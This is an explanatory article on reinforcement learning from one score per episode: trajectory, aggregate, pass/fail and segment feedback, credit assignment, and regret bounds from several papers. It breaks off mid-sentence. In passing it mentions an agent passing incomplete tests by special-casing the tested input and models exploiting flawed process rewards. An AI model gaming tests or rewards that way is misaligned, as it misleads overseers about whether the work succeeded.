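# Learning from one score per episode: trajectory-level and aggregate reward feedback

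## What does it mean to score a whole episode instead of each step?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent, or learner) improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, which measures how well it is doing. The reward comes from the judgement of an overseer, which can be a person or a system, such as a teacher, a customer or a suite of automatic tests. Standard theory assumes one reward after every action, but overseers often give a single score to a complete run. This is called trajectory-level feedback, or aggregate feedback. The learner then knows roughly how well the whole run went, and has to work out from such scores which of its actions to keep.

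### One software task, 100 steps, one grade

Suppose an agent built on a language model has to fix a bug in a large program. Starting from the bug report, it takes 100 actions, most of them edits and test runs. The last action submits a patch, the set of changes it proposes. A grader checks the patch and returns one grade, and the other 99 actions get no feedback of their own. This length is realistic, since *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents of this kind with at most 100 exchanges between model and tools per attempt. The reward for each attempt there is a pass or fail on the finished patch.

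The *state* is the situation the agent is in, with everything that matters for what can happen next. For a software agent, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, count the file system, the source code and the running processes as the state. The agent never has all of that in view. It reads the output of its commands and keeps a history of what it did and what came back, and that history stands in for the state. (Much of the mathematical theory assumes something easier: the learner observes the state itself, and there are only S states and A actions.)

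An *action* is one command, and a *step* is a state together with the action the agent takes there. The *policy* is the rule that picks the next action, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Here the language model is the policy. An *episode*, also called a trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run. The *horizon* H is the number of steps in an episode, so H = 100 in the example, and K is the number of episodes the agent plays.

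A *step reward* r(s, a) is the average worth of taking action a in state s. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) puts step rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, so the total for a 100-step episode lies between 0 and 100. A useful edit might be worth 0.9 and a pointless one 0.1. The theory assumes that these numbers exist, though no grader has to write them down, and describes what happens when the learner never observes them individually.

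The *value* V(s) of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there to the end if it carries on with its present policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a. Their difference is the *advantage*:

$$\text{advantage}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

If the only reward is a 1 for a passing patch, the value is the chance of passing. Say that chance is 50 per cent at step 40. If rewriting the date parser next would raise it to 70 per cent, that action has an advantage of +0.2. If deleting an awkward function would instead lower it to 10 per cent, that action's advantage is −0.4.

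A step's reward can differ from its advantage, as the software task shows. Golubev and colleagues start from a reward that is 0 at every step except the last, where it is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Opening the right file at step 3 therefore earns no reward at that step, but it may have a large advantage because most of the later success depends on it. To improve, the agent needs the advantage, or something that ranks actions in the same way. Even a learner with a reward for every step has to work out how each step affects the ones after it.

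*Regret* measures the price of learning. It adds up, over all K episodes, the gap between what the best policy would earn on average and what the learner's policy of the moment earns on average:

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{*}(s_1^k)-V^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)\right).$$

Here $s_1^k$ is the starting state of episode k, $\pi_k$ is the policy the learner uses in it, and $V^{*}$ is the value under the best policy. If the best policy repairs 80 per cent of bugs and the learner's repairs 30 per cent, the learner loses 0.5 per episode, or 500 over 1,000 episodes if it never improves. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

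### Why overseers score whole episodes

The obvious reason to score whole episodes is that it takes fewer judgements. Grading 1,000 episodes of the software task takes 1,000 judgements, compared with 100,000 for grading every step. For language models, step labels require either expensive human annotation or a complicated automatic substitute, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025).

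Efroni and colleagues open with two examples of why scoring each step can be impractical. The first is a self-driving car. Standard reinforcement learning would need a number for every action the car takes in every situation it meets. A person asked to supply these numbers might refuse because the job is so tedious, or might take longer than the algorithm's designer can wait. The second is a user interface with several stages, which a designer wants to tune with users' help. Each extra question about a stage wears down users' patience, and impatient users may rate the interface lower, so the questions can distort the ratings. A bigger budget would pay for more raters for the car but would not obviously help with the interface, which makes the interface the better argument for asking for only one score per episode.

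Some tasks also have nothing sensible to score until the end. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot that has to fold a pile of clothes. Anyone can check whether the clothes ended up folded, but it is not clear how many points a single arm movement deserves. An edit at step 12 of the software task is hard to score for the same reason, since it may break forty tests and still be the first half of a correct repair.

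Still, the final result isn't always the right thing to grade. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) offers a rule of thumb: use outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of the result, and step feedback for most others. Test suites are often incomplete. If the tests try only one input, for example, an agent can pass by writing a special case for it.

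### What the learner observes, and what it lacks

Several other arrangements fall between a reward for every step and one grade for the whole episode, and small differences between them matter a good deal. The table applies each to the 100-step software task.

| Form of feedback | What the learner observes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A reward per step | All states and actions, and a reward after each of the 100 steps | The effect of each step on later steps, which it must estimate from many episodes |
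| A sum per segment | All states and actions, and one total for each of m parts (with m = 5, one per 20 steps) | How each total divides among the steps of its segment |
| A sum per episode | All states and actions, and one noisy total | How the total divides among the 100 steps |
| A pass or fail verdict | All states and actions, and a single yes or no | Which steps decided the verdict, and whether it was a near miss or hopeless |
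| A preference between two episodes | All states and actions of both, and which one the overseer prefers | Which steps made the difference, how big it was, and whether either episode was any good |
| A total with the steps unseen | The total, and the policy it chose to run | Which states the episode passed through, as well as how the total divides |

The first three rows form a scale. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) vary the number of segments, m. At m = 100 each segment is one step, and at m = 1 the whole episode gets one total. They also study a version in which each segment gets a yes or no. Efroni and colleagues call the sum per episode trajectory feedback. Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025) call it aggregate bandit feedback in *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs*,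 and count losses instead of rewards.

Efroni and colleagues note that a learner can compute the total from the step rewards but generally can't recover the step rewards from the total alone. A total of 61 gives one equation with up to 100 unknowns. But the learner knows which steps it took, so it can compare episodes. If two episodes match except at step 57 and their totals are 61.0 and 60.4, then, ignoring noise, the 0.6 difference comes from step 57. Real episodes rarely differ at only one step, because a change at step 57 tends to change everything after it. The learner can still use many overlapping episodes to work out the step rewards, if the totals are sums of those rewards.

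That comparison is impossible in the last row of the table. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026) study a learner that picks a policy, runs it, and sees only the total reward. It does not know which states came up, so it does not know which of the policy's choices it tried. A software agent normally avoids this problem by keeping a log, but an operator who gets a monthly satisfaction figure for a system without logs would face it.

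Chatterji and colleagues describe a pass or fail verdict as weaker feedback than a preference, but it is probably better to think of each as missing different information. When two attempts fail, a preference would show which came closer to passing, but only the verdicts show that both failed. Either kind of feedback can also be noisy. Chatterji and colleagues model the verdict as a random draw whose odds depend on the whole episode, so the same episode could pass today and fail tomorrow. Flaky software tests have a similar problem, giving different results on identical code.

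### Outcome reward, process reward and credit

Work on language models has its own pair of terms. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for a task x and a final answer y,

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x,y)=\text{correct}\},$$

which is 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. A *process reward* gives a score to every intermediate step, in the light of the task and the steps up to that point, and adds the scores up. If $r_t$ is the score of step t, an episode of H steps earns

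$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H.$$

This resembles the sum of step rewards in the theory, but those rewards define the goal, so a policy that earns more of them is better by definition. A process reward is usually someone's opinion of whether a step was sound. An agent can make 99 sensible moves and one fatal one, collect a high process reward, and submit a patch that doesn't work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two drawbacks of process rewards: they are harder to collect, and easier for a model to exploit if their designer gets them slightly wrong. Outcome rewards are easy to collect where a checker exists, but they don't show which step caused the result.

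Finding that step is the *credit assignment problem*. The name goes back to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the problem of estimating, from experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. In one of the survey's examples, the first action alone determines whether the agent gets the reward, so the later actions in a successful episode contribute nothing. Similarly, the software agent might find the faulty line at step 3 and then spend twenty steps tidying comments, which receive the same grade even though they didn't help fix the bug. The same problem arises with failures. Under common methods that apply a single episode score to every action, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same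 penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it, as Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*.

An action's credit also depends on the reference action it is compared with and on how the episode continues afterward. Zhang defines credit as the difference in expected final reward between two branches that start from the same state, one taking the actual action and the other taking the reference action, and then continue under the same rules. The advantage is the special case in which the policy samples the reference action and chooses all later actions in both branches.

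### Coarse, rare, and perhaps not a sum

People tend to run three separate difficulties together under the heading of "sparse reward", though the remedies differ.

A score that covers many steps at once is coarse, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a single final reward as becoming both sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer. Zhang cites one software set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per episode. A pass or fail grade gives one bit of feedback for an entire episode of that length.

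Coarse scores can still be plentiful. An automatic test suite can grade ten thousand patches if someone pays for the computing time. An expert who annotates every step of two episodes a week produces fine scores, but few of them. Useful feedback can also be rare when there are many scores but nearly all are the same. Golubev and colleagues run ten attempts at each task and compare each attempt's reward with the average of the ten. If all ten earn the same reward, every difference is zero, so they drop the group from training because it offers nothing to learn from. An agent facing tasks far beyond its ability can therefore receive many scores and no usable feedback.

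The remaining difficulty, which more grades cannot fix, is that the grade may not be a sum of step rewards at all. Suppose the bug needs two edits, one in the parser and one in the code that calls it. Either edit alone leaves the test failing and is worth 0, but together they are worth 1, which is not the sum of their separate values. If the state records whether the parser edit is already in place, the second edit can earn 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the grade is a sum again. Golubev and colleagues do something like this when they count the whole file system as part of the state, which makes the number of states astronomical. Even a full file system is not enough for some grades. A reviewer may fail an episode because the agent sent a password to an outside server at step 20, even though the final files show no trace of it. Chatterji and colleagues allow for grades that depend on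 the whole episode, and in their setting the best next action can depend on everything the agent has done so far.

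## How much is lost when only the total reward of an episode is seen?

If the score is a sum of fixed step rewards and the learner sees every step it takes, each episode gives it one linear equation. The unknowns are the rewards for each kind of step, the coefficients count how often each kind occurred, and the right-hand side is the total. How much the learner loses by seeing only totals depends on which equations it has collected and how noisy they are.

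### Which step rewards the totals determine

Take three kinds of step, a, b and c, with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and let every episode have two steps. Three different episodes give the learner

$$r_a+r_b=1.5,\qquad r_b+r_c=0.5,\qquad r_a+r_c=1.$$

Adding the equations and halving gives $r_a+r_b+r_c=1.5$. Subtracting each equation from that gives the individual rewards, which the learner never observed, as $r_c=0$, $r_a=1$ and $r_b=0.5$.

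Without the last episode, the rewards (1 + t, 0.5 − t, t) fit the two remaining totals for any number t, because the shift (t, −t, t) cancels within both episodes. It doesn't cancel in the episode {a, c}, whose predicted total becomes 1 + 2t. If t is 0.3, that total is 1.6, which is higher than both observed totals. If t is −0.3, it is 0.4. The learner therefore has to run {a, c} to determine which episode is best.

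(The example has a quirk. If the learner knows that step rewards lie between 0 and 1, only t = 0 survives, because a and c already sit at the two ends of the range. With rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 the range no longer helps enough: any t from −0.2 to 0.2 fits, and {a, c} could be worth anything from 0.6 to 1.4, against 1.3 for {a, b}.)

Other ambiguities are harmless. If a step's reward can depend on when the step happens, adding 0.2 to every reward available at time step 1 and subtracting 0.2 from every reward available at time step 2 doesn't change the total of any possible episode, because every episode passes through both time steps once. The learner can't detect this shift from totals, however much data it has, but the shift doesn't affect how policies compare. Similarly, if the software agent can't open a file without also reading it, the totals determine only the combined value of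 the two actions, which is all the agent needs to choose a policy. (That would change if someone gave the agent a tool that lets it do one without the other.) So the learner can find the best policy without finding the true step rewards. It only needs to rule out shifts that would change the total of some episode it could produce.

Even when the equations can be solved, noise increases the number of episodes the learner needs. Efroni and colleagues let each step's reward vary randomly between 0 and 1, independently of the other steps, so the total of a 100-step episode can have a standard deviation of up to 5. In the earlier example, the two episodes differ only at step 57, where their average rewards differ by 0.6. To estimate that difference from the totals with a standard error of 0.3, the learner may need about 560 such pairs of episodes, because the other 99 steps add nearly all of the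 noise but don't affect the average difference. If it saw the reward at step 57 directly, about six pairs would be enough.

### Least squares on visit counts

Efroni and colleagues build their algorithms on this system of equations. In their model a step's reward depends on the state and the action and not on the time, so there are SA unknowns. After episode k the learner writes down a vector $\hat d_k$ with one entry for each state–action pair, which counts how often the pair occurred. Given those counts, the total should on average be $\hat d_k^{\top} r$. The learner then picks the rewards that best explain all the totals $\hat V_1,\dots,\hat V_k$ so far:

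$$\hat r_k=\arg\min_r\ \sum_{l=1}^{k}\left(\hat d_l^{\top}r-\hat V_l\right)^2+\lambda\lVert r\rVert^2 .$$

This is regularised least squares. The term with λ pulls the estimates towards zero, which guarantees a unique answer even when the equations leave some rewards open. The solution has a closed form,

$$\hat r_k=A_k^{-1}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\hat d_l\hat V_l,\qquad A_k=\lambda I+\sum_{l=1}^{k}\hat d_l\hat d_l^{\top}.$$

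A unique answer can still be wrong. If the learner runs {a, b} and {b, c} over and over and never tries {a, c}, its estimate settles near (0.83, 0.67, −0.17). Those numbers reproduce both observed totals, and they predict 0.67 for {a, c}, whose true total is 1. The learner therefore needs an error bar for each prediction, and the matrix $A_k$ provides one. With high probability the true rewards lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate,

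$$\lVert r-\hat r_k\rVert_{A_k}\le \ell_k,$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_A=\sqrt{x^{\top}Ax}$ and $\ell_k$ is of order $\sqrt{SAH}$ if one ignores logarithms. It follows that the predicted total for an episode with visit counts d is off by at most $\ell_k\lVert d\rVert_{A_k^{-1}}$. After 100 runs each of {a, b} and {b, c}, with λ = 2 (Efroni and colleagues set λ equal to H), the factor $\lVert d\rVert_{A_k^{-1}}$ is 0.10 for {a, b} and 0.82 for {a, c}. The ellipsoid is thin in the directions the learner has measured and long in the direction (1, −1, 1), where the invisible shift lives.

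If the learner also knows the *dynamics*, meaning the probability that each action leads to each next state, it can compute the expected visit counts $d_\pi$ of any policy π. The policy's value is then $d_\pi^{\top}r$. Choosing a policy amounts to choosing a vector from a known set, and the learner observes that vector's product with the unknown r, plus noise. This is a *linear bandit*, a problem with a well-developed theory. Efroni and colleagues use its algorithms, except that they estimate r from the actual visit counts instead of the expected ones. This helps when the dynamics are unknown, because the learner can always get the actual counts from its record of the episode, so mistakes in its model of the dynamics can't distort its reward estimates.

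The first algorithm they borrow is OFUL, which works by optimism. Before each episode it chooses the policy that maximises

$$d_\pi^{\top}\hat r_{k-1}+\ell_{k-1}\lVert d_\pi\rVert_{A_{k-1}^{-1}},$$

the predicted total plus the error bar. In the example the large error bar on {a, c} outweighs its low predicted total, so the learner runs exactly the episode it was missing. The regret bound comes out of two estimates. The learner loses at most about twice the error bar in each episode. And running an episode shrinks the error bars of all similar ones, so the factors $\lVert d_{\pi_k}\rVert_{A_{k-1}^{-1}}$ add up to no more than order $\sqrt{SAHK}$ over K episodes. Multiplying by $\ell_k\approx\sqrt{SAH}$ gives a regret of order $SAH\sqrt K$.

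OFUL is hard to run. Planning usually relies on dynamic programming, which finds the best action for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on back to the start. This works because the value of an action in a given state doesn't depend on what happened earlier. The error bar breaks this condition, since the bonus for including c depends on whether the episode also contains a or b. OFUL therefore has to maximise a convex function over all policies, a type of problem that is NP-hard in general.

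Thompson sampling avoids the problem by replacing the bonus with a random draw. The algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the estimated rewards, with covariance proportional to $A_{k-1}^{-1}$, and plans as if the perturbed rewards were the true ones. In the example, most of the noise falls along (1, −1, 1). Some draws therefore raise a and c and lower b enough that {a, c} looks best, and the learner tries it. The perturbed rewards are ordinary step rewards, so dynamic programming works again. However, the regret bound is $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt K$, which is $\sqrt{SA}$ times the bound for OFUL.

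When the dynamics are also unknown, Efroni and colleagues estimate them from observed transitions and add a bonus of about $H/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ for each state-action pair, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of visits to that pair. The regret bound becomes $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$ when $SA$ is at least $H$. Drawing the noise takes on the order of $(SA)^3$ operations per episode. The learner can avoid most of this computation by updating the matrix only when its determinant has grown by a set factor, which hardly affects the regret.

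A much simpler approach, a policy-gradient method, skips the reward estimates and makes the actions of high-scoring episodes more likely. Efroni and colleagues point out that when good episodes are hard to find by chance, the number of episodes this method needs can grow exponentially with H.

### Matching the rate for step rewards

For a learner that observes the reward at every step, Efroni and colleagues quote a minimax regret (the best worst-case guarantee any algorithm can have) of order $\sqrt{SAHT}$, which equals $H\sqrt{SAK}$ because the total number of steps is $T = KH$. Their own bound for a learner that sees only episode totals and doesn't know the dynamics is larger by a factor of $S^{3/2}A\sqrt H$, which is 400 in an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode. They left open how much of this gap is unavoidable when only totals are seen and how much comes from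 their method.

Very little of it was real, at least in the long run. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, reach a regret of order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}$$

asymptotically. This looks worse than $H\sqrt{SAK}$ by a factor $\sqrt H$, but the two formulas count states differently. The smaller one applies when the dynamics are the same at every time step. If they may change from step to step, each state at each time is effectively a state of its own, and replacing S by SH turns $H\sqrt{SAK}$ into $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. In that model the rate for totals matches the rate for step rewards.

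Zhang and colleagues credit two new ingredients. One is a tighter confidence region for the rewards, which they get by combining the structure of trajectory feedback with linear-bandit techniques. A tighter region rules out more reward functions, so the learner spends fewer episodes on policies that look good only under wrong ones. The other is a reference transition model that guides exploration. To find an episode that would expose a shift like (t, −t, t), the learner has to predict which steps a policy will visit, so it needs some model of the dynamics before it knows them well.

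A rough calculation helps explain why hiding all the step rewards does not worsen the rate. In a problem with one state, H time steps, and A actions at each step, the best action can differ from step to step, so the learner faces H bandit problems at once, each a repeated choice among A options with noisy results. Regret in one such problem grows like $\sigma\sqrt{AK}$, where σ is the size of the noise. With step rewards, σ is about 1, and the regret summed over the H problems is about $H\sqrt{AK}$. With only totals, each problem also picks up the noise from all the others. Independent noise partly cancels, so σ is about $\sqrt H$ and the summed regret is about $H^{3/2}\sqrt{AK}$. Spreading the episodes over S such states multiplies both figures by $\sqrt S$, so the regret with totals is about $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$.

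Seeing only totals increases regret by a factor of $\sqrt H$ in this calculation, where the learner knows the dynamics. A learner that has to discover the dynamics has regret of about $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ even if it sees every step reward, because one early transition can decide nearly all of its later reward. The extra regret from seeing only totals is of the same order, so it doesn't change the rate. This fits the finding in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du et al., 2025) that splitting the episode into more segments, each with its own sum, doesn't reduce regret significantly.

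The word "asymptotically" matters a great deal here. It means that the bound takes this form only once K is large enough. Bounds of this kind usually come with extra terms that grow more slowly than $\sqrt K$, or not at all, but contain high powers of S, A and H. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, whose losses may change between episodes, prove a bound of

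$$H^3S\sqrt{AK}+H^4S^3A$$

for unknown dynamics. In the small environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the second term is 40 million, and the first doesn't catch up with it until the learner has played 4 million episodes. If one ignores constants and logarithms, the whole bound is no better than the trivial one (losing everything in every episode) until about 10 million episodes. An algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, of course. But a matching asymptotic rate is no evidence that totals are nearly as good as step rewards over the first thousand episodes.

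All of these results also require the learner to see its own steps. Without visit counts, it knows each episode's total reward but not the equation relating that total to the rewards of individual steps. When the steps are hidden, Zhuo and colleagues still get regret that grows as the square root of the number of episodes, but with a factor exponential in H, and they show that some such factor is unavoidable.

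### Losses that change from episode to episode

Least squares assumes that one fixed set of step rewards lies behind all the totals. This assumption fails if, for example, a human overseer grades more strictly in the afternoon or changes their mind about what matters. Theorists cover all such cases by letting an *adversary* choose the step losses for each episode, in any pattern. The learner then competes with the single policy that would have had the lowest total loss over all K episodes.

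In 2021, Cohen and colleagues gave the first algorithm for adversarial losses when the learner sees only each episode's total loss. According to Lancewicki and Mansour, they treated the problem as a linear bandit whose choices are distorted, because the learner selects visit counts using its model of the dynamics and the real dynamics produce somewhat different ones. Their regret bound is $H^5S^6A^{5/2}\sqrt K$. Its growth in K is optimal, but the factor $S^6$ is a million with only 10 states.

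Lancewicki and Mansour cut this down with a neat observation. To improve a policy in a state s, a learner would normally estimate Q(s, a), the expected loss from that point to the end of the episode. It can't do this directly from totals, because it doesn't know how much of a total came before s. So they define a different quantity, the *U-function*, as the expected loss over the *entire* episode given that the learner visits s at step h and takes action a there. It is the sum of two parts,

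$$U_h(s,a)=W_h(s)+Q_h(s,a),$$

where $W_h(s)$ is the expected loss before step h. That loss has already happened when the learner picks its action, so it is the same for every action in s. Say the learner has lost 3 on average by the time it reaches s, and will lose another 2 if it takes one action and another 5 if it takes an alternative. The Q-values are 2 and 5 and the U-values are 5 and 8. Both put the first action ahead by 3, which is all that the learner needs in order to choose. The argument does require a policy that looks only at the current state and time. If the policy also took account of how badly the episode had gone so far, the action could correlate with the earlier losses and the difference would no longer cancel.

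U can be estimated from the total alone. If the policy visits s at step h and takes a there in 10 per cent of episodes, the learner multiplies the total by 10 whenever that happens and records 0 otherwise. On average this gives exactly U. Individual estimates can vary widely when the probability is very small, so the algorithm adds a small constant to the probability before dividing. This makes the estimates much less variable but slightly biased. Within each state, the algorithm then lowers the probability of actions with high estimated loss, by a factor exponential in the estimate. A bonus makes it more likely to visit states that its current policy rarely reaches but the best policy might.

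With known dynamics, the regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ when SA is at least H². No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, and the proof uses nearly the same construction as the rough calculation above. The first step sends the learner to one of S states at random, where it stays for the rest of the episode. It faces a separate bandit problem at every step but sees only the total loss. The worst case there is $H^2\sqrt{AK}$ per state (if the learner spent all K episodes in it) instead of $H^{3/2}\sqrt{AK}$. The extra $\sqrt H$ arises because an adversary can push all the losses in an episode up or down together, so the noise doesn't cancel and σ is about H instead of $\sqrt H$. Similarly, an overseer whose mood shifts the score of the whole episode is harder to learn from than one who makes small independent errors about each step.

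Most graders are presumably not adversaries, and an algorithm built for the worst case may be needlessly cautious with an ordinary one. Ito and colleagues therefore look for a single algorithm that does well in both situations without being told which one it is in. With known dynamics, theirs keeps the $\sqrt K$ rate against an adversary. If the losses instead come from a fixed distribution, its regret is of order

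$$\sum_{s,\ a\neq\pi^*(s)}\frac{\log K}{\Delta(s,a)},$$

where Δ(s, a) is how much worse action a is in state s than the best action $\pi^*(s)$. The difference is large over long runs. Going from 10,000 episodes to a million multiplies $\sqrt K$ by 10 and log K by only 1.5. The formula is less impressive if two actions are almost equally good, because Δ is then close to zero and the bound blows up. Ito and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, which sums over the states the best policy reaches.

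Their loss estimates rely on one of the harmless ambiguities. Replacing every step loss with the action's advantage under a reference policy changes every policy's expected total by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The learner can therefore use these advantages without needing the original losses.

They also cover the intermediate case, where losses come from a fixed distribution apart from some corruption of total size C. An overseer who is consistent except on occasional bad days would be an example. If the regret without corruption is U (unrelated to the U-function), the regret with corruption is of order $U+\sqrt{UC}$. With unknown dynamics, the regret for well-behaved losses still grows at most as the square of a logarithm, but with a much larger factor in front.

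For coding agents, predictions of the reward at each turn may help make up for the missing step rewards. In *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026), the learner chooses at every turn among several policies for steering an agent, and sees only the summed reward of each finished task. Before each turn, it also gets a prediction of the reward each policy would produce in that turn. The predictions may be wrong, and the regret guarantee depends on how large their errors are.

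### Too many states to list

Every bound so far grows with S. That is hopeless for a software agent, whose state includes a whole file system. Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, replace the list of states with features. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions, rewards and dynamics.) Each state–action pair has a known vector of d numbers, and the model assumes that both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in that vector. The episode total is then linear in the features of its H steps laid end to end, with dH unknown coefficients, and the learner can fit them by least squares as before. The regret is of order

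$$\sqrt{d^5H^7K},$$

whatever the number of states. The growth in K is optimal, though nothing suggests that the powers of d and H are.

Cassel and colleagues explore in a new way, by drawing several random perturbations, planning with each of them, and following the plan with the highest predicted value. A single perturbation, as in Thompson sampling, would make the learner optimistic only some of the time, and the analysis would have to deal with the episodes in which it isn't. If each draw had a one-in-four chance of being optimistic, 20 draws would all fail to be optimistic only about three times in a thousand. As a standard safeguard, algorithms that see step rewards cut off value estimates below 0 and above H. With totals, this cut-off biases the perturbed estimates, so Cassel and colleagues use a much wider range that is symmetric around zero.

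These results depend heavily on linearity. For some richer classes of reward function, the gap between learning from totals and learning from step rewards becomes exponential.

### The bounds on one scale

Published bounds for this problem use different conventions, so comparing them without conversion can be off by a power of H. In the table, each step's reward or loss lies between 0 and 1, so totals can reach H. The dynamics may change between time steps, and S is the number of states at each step. Efroni and colleagues assume fixed dynamics, and Lancewicki and Mansour convert that bound by replacing S with SH. Ito and colleagues scale the total loss to lie between 0 and 1 and count the states of all time steps together. Their bound against an adversary, when the dynamics are known, is $\sqrt{SAHK}$. Replacing S with SH and multiplying by H turns this into $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$, which agrees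 with Lancewicki and Mansour.

The bounds for step rewards also depend on what $S$ counts. *Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (2024) lists $HS\sqrt{AK}$ for adversarial losses and unknown dynamics. If $S$ there counts the states of all time steps, the bound becomes $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ on the table's scale, which matches the bound Lancewicki and Mansour give.

The average loss per episode falls like $1/\sqrt K$, so a learner with H times the regret needs H² times as many episodes to reach the same average. For episodes of 100 steps, that is 10,000 times as many. With known dynamics, the factor of H in the regret is a proven worst case. With unknown dynamics and an adversary, it is only the gap between the best algorithms so far, and the optimal rate is unknown for both kinds of feedback. All entries omit constants, logarithms in the $\sqrt K$ bounds, and terms that matter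 only for small K.

| Setting | Regret with totals only | Regret with step rewards | Factor lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewards, unknown dynamics (Efroni and colleagues) | $H^{7/2}S^2A^{3/2}\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $H^2S^{3/2}A$ |
| Fixed rewards, unknown dynamics, large K (Zhang and colleagues) | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | none |
| Adversarial losses, known dynamics (Lancewicki and Mansour; Ito and colleagues) | $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | $H$ |
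| Adversarial losses, unknown dynamics (Cohen and colleagues) | $H^5S^6A^{5/2}\sqrt K$ | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | $H^3S^5A^2$ |
| Adversarial losses, unknown dynamics (Lancewicki and Mansour) | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}$ | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | $H$ |
| Losses from a fixed distribution, known dynamics (Ito and colleagues) | $H^2\sum \log K/\Delta(s,a)$ | also logarithmic in K | depends on the gaps Δ |

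## What changes when the score is only pass or fail, and does cutting the episode into segments help?

A pass or fail verdict can depend on the same step rewards as a total, but it gives the learner much less to work with. Du et al. keep the link between rewards and verdicts as simple as possible. They cut an episode of H steps into m segments of equal length, and the overseer gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The chance of a thumbs up is

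$$P(\text{thumbs up})=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in\text{segment}} r(s_t,a_t)\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here σ is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A segment with a total of 0 passes 50 per cent of the time, one with a total of 2 passes 88 per cent, and one with a total of −2 passes 12 per cent. Step rewards here lie between −r_max and r_max, so a bad step can cancel a good one. When m = 1, the overseer gives one verdict on the whole episode.

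The goal is still the highest expected sum of rewards, and the verdicts are only evidence about what those rewards are. (Chatterji and colleagues instead try to maximise the chance of a pass itself, which is a different problem.)

### Why nearly identical verdicts teach so little

In an episode of H = 20 steps with r_max = 0.5, the total is 10 if every step is as good as possible, and the overseer fails about 45 such episodes in a million. If one of those steps is replaced with a mediocre one worth 0, the total drops to 9.5 and the overseer fails about 75 in a million. The sigmoid is almost flat at such high totals, so a real difference in reward hardly changes the verdicts. This is called *saturation*, and it also happens at very low totals, where nearly every episode fails.

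Cutting the episode into segments leaves fewer steps in each sum. With five segments of four steps, the weak step lowers its segment's total from 2 to 1.5 and the chance of a thumbs up from 88 to 82 per cent. The table shows how many runs of each version the learner needs before the expected difference in pass rates reaches two standard errors. It also shows the number of verdicts, assuming the overseer judges every segment, and the factor exp(H r_max / 2m) from the regret bounds.

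| Segments m | Highest segment total | Runs of each version | Verdicts on each version | exp(H r_max / 2m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 550,000 | 550,000 | 148 |
| 2 | 5 | 3,800 | 7,600 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 250 | 1,300 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 130 | 2,600 | 1.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few cuts. Going from five segments to twenty halves the number of runs needed but doubles the number of verdicts, because the sigmoid is already fairly steep at a total of 2.

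### Learning step rewards from thumbs up and down

The algorithm that Du et al. propose, SegBiTS, closely resembles the Thompson sampling method for totals. It assumes that the learner knows the dynamics. Before each episode it looks for the step rewards that would have made the verdicts so far most probable:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\ \sum_{\text{past segments}}\Big[y\log\sigma(\phi^\top\theta)+(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(\phi^\top\theta)\big)\Big]-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

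Here θ contains the step rewards, φ contains the visit counts for one segment, and y is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. The method fits θ by maximum likelihood instead of least squares, with the same kind of penalty on large rewards.

The counterpart of the earlier matrix $A_k$ is

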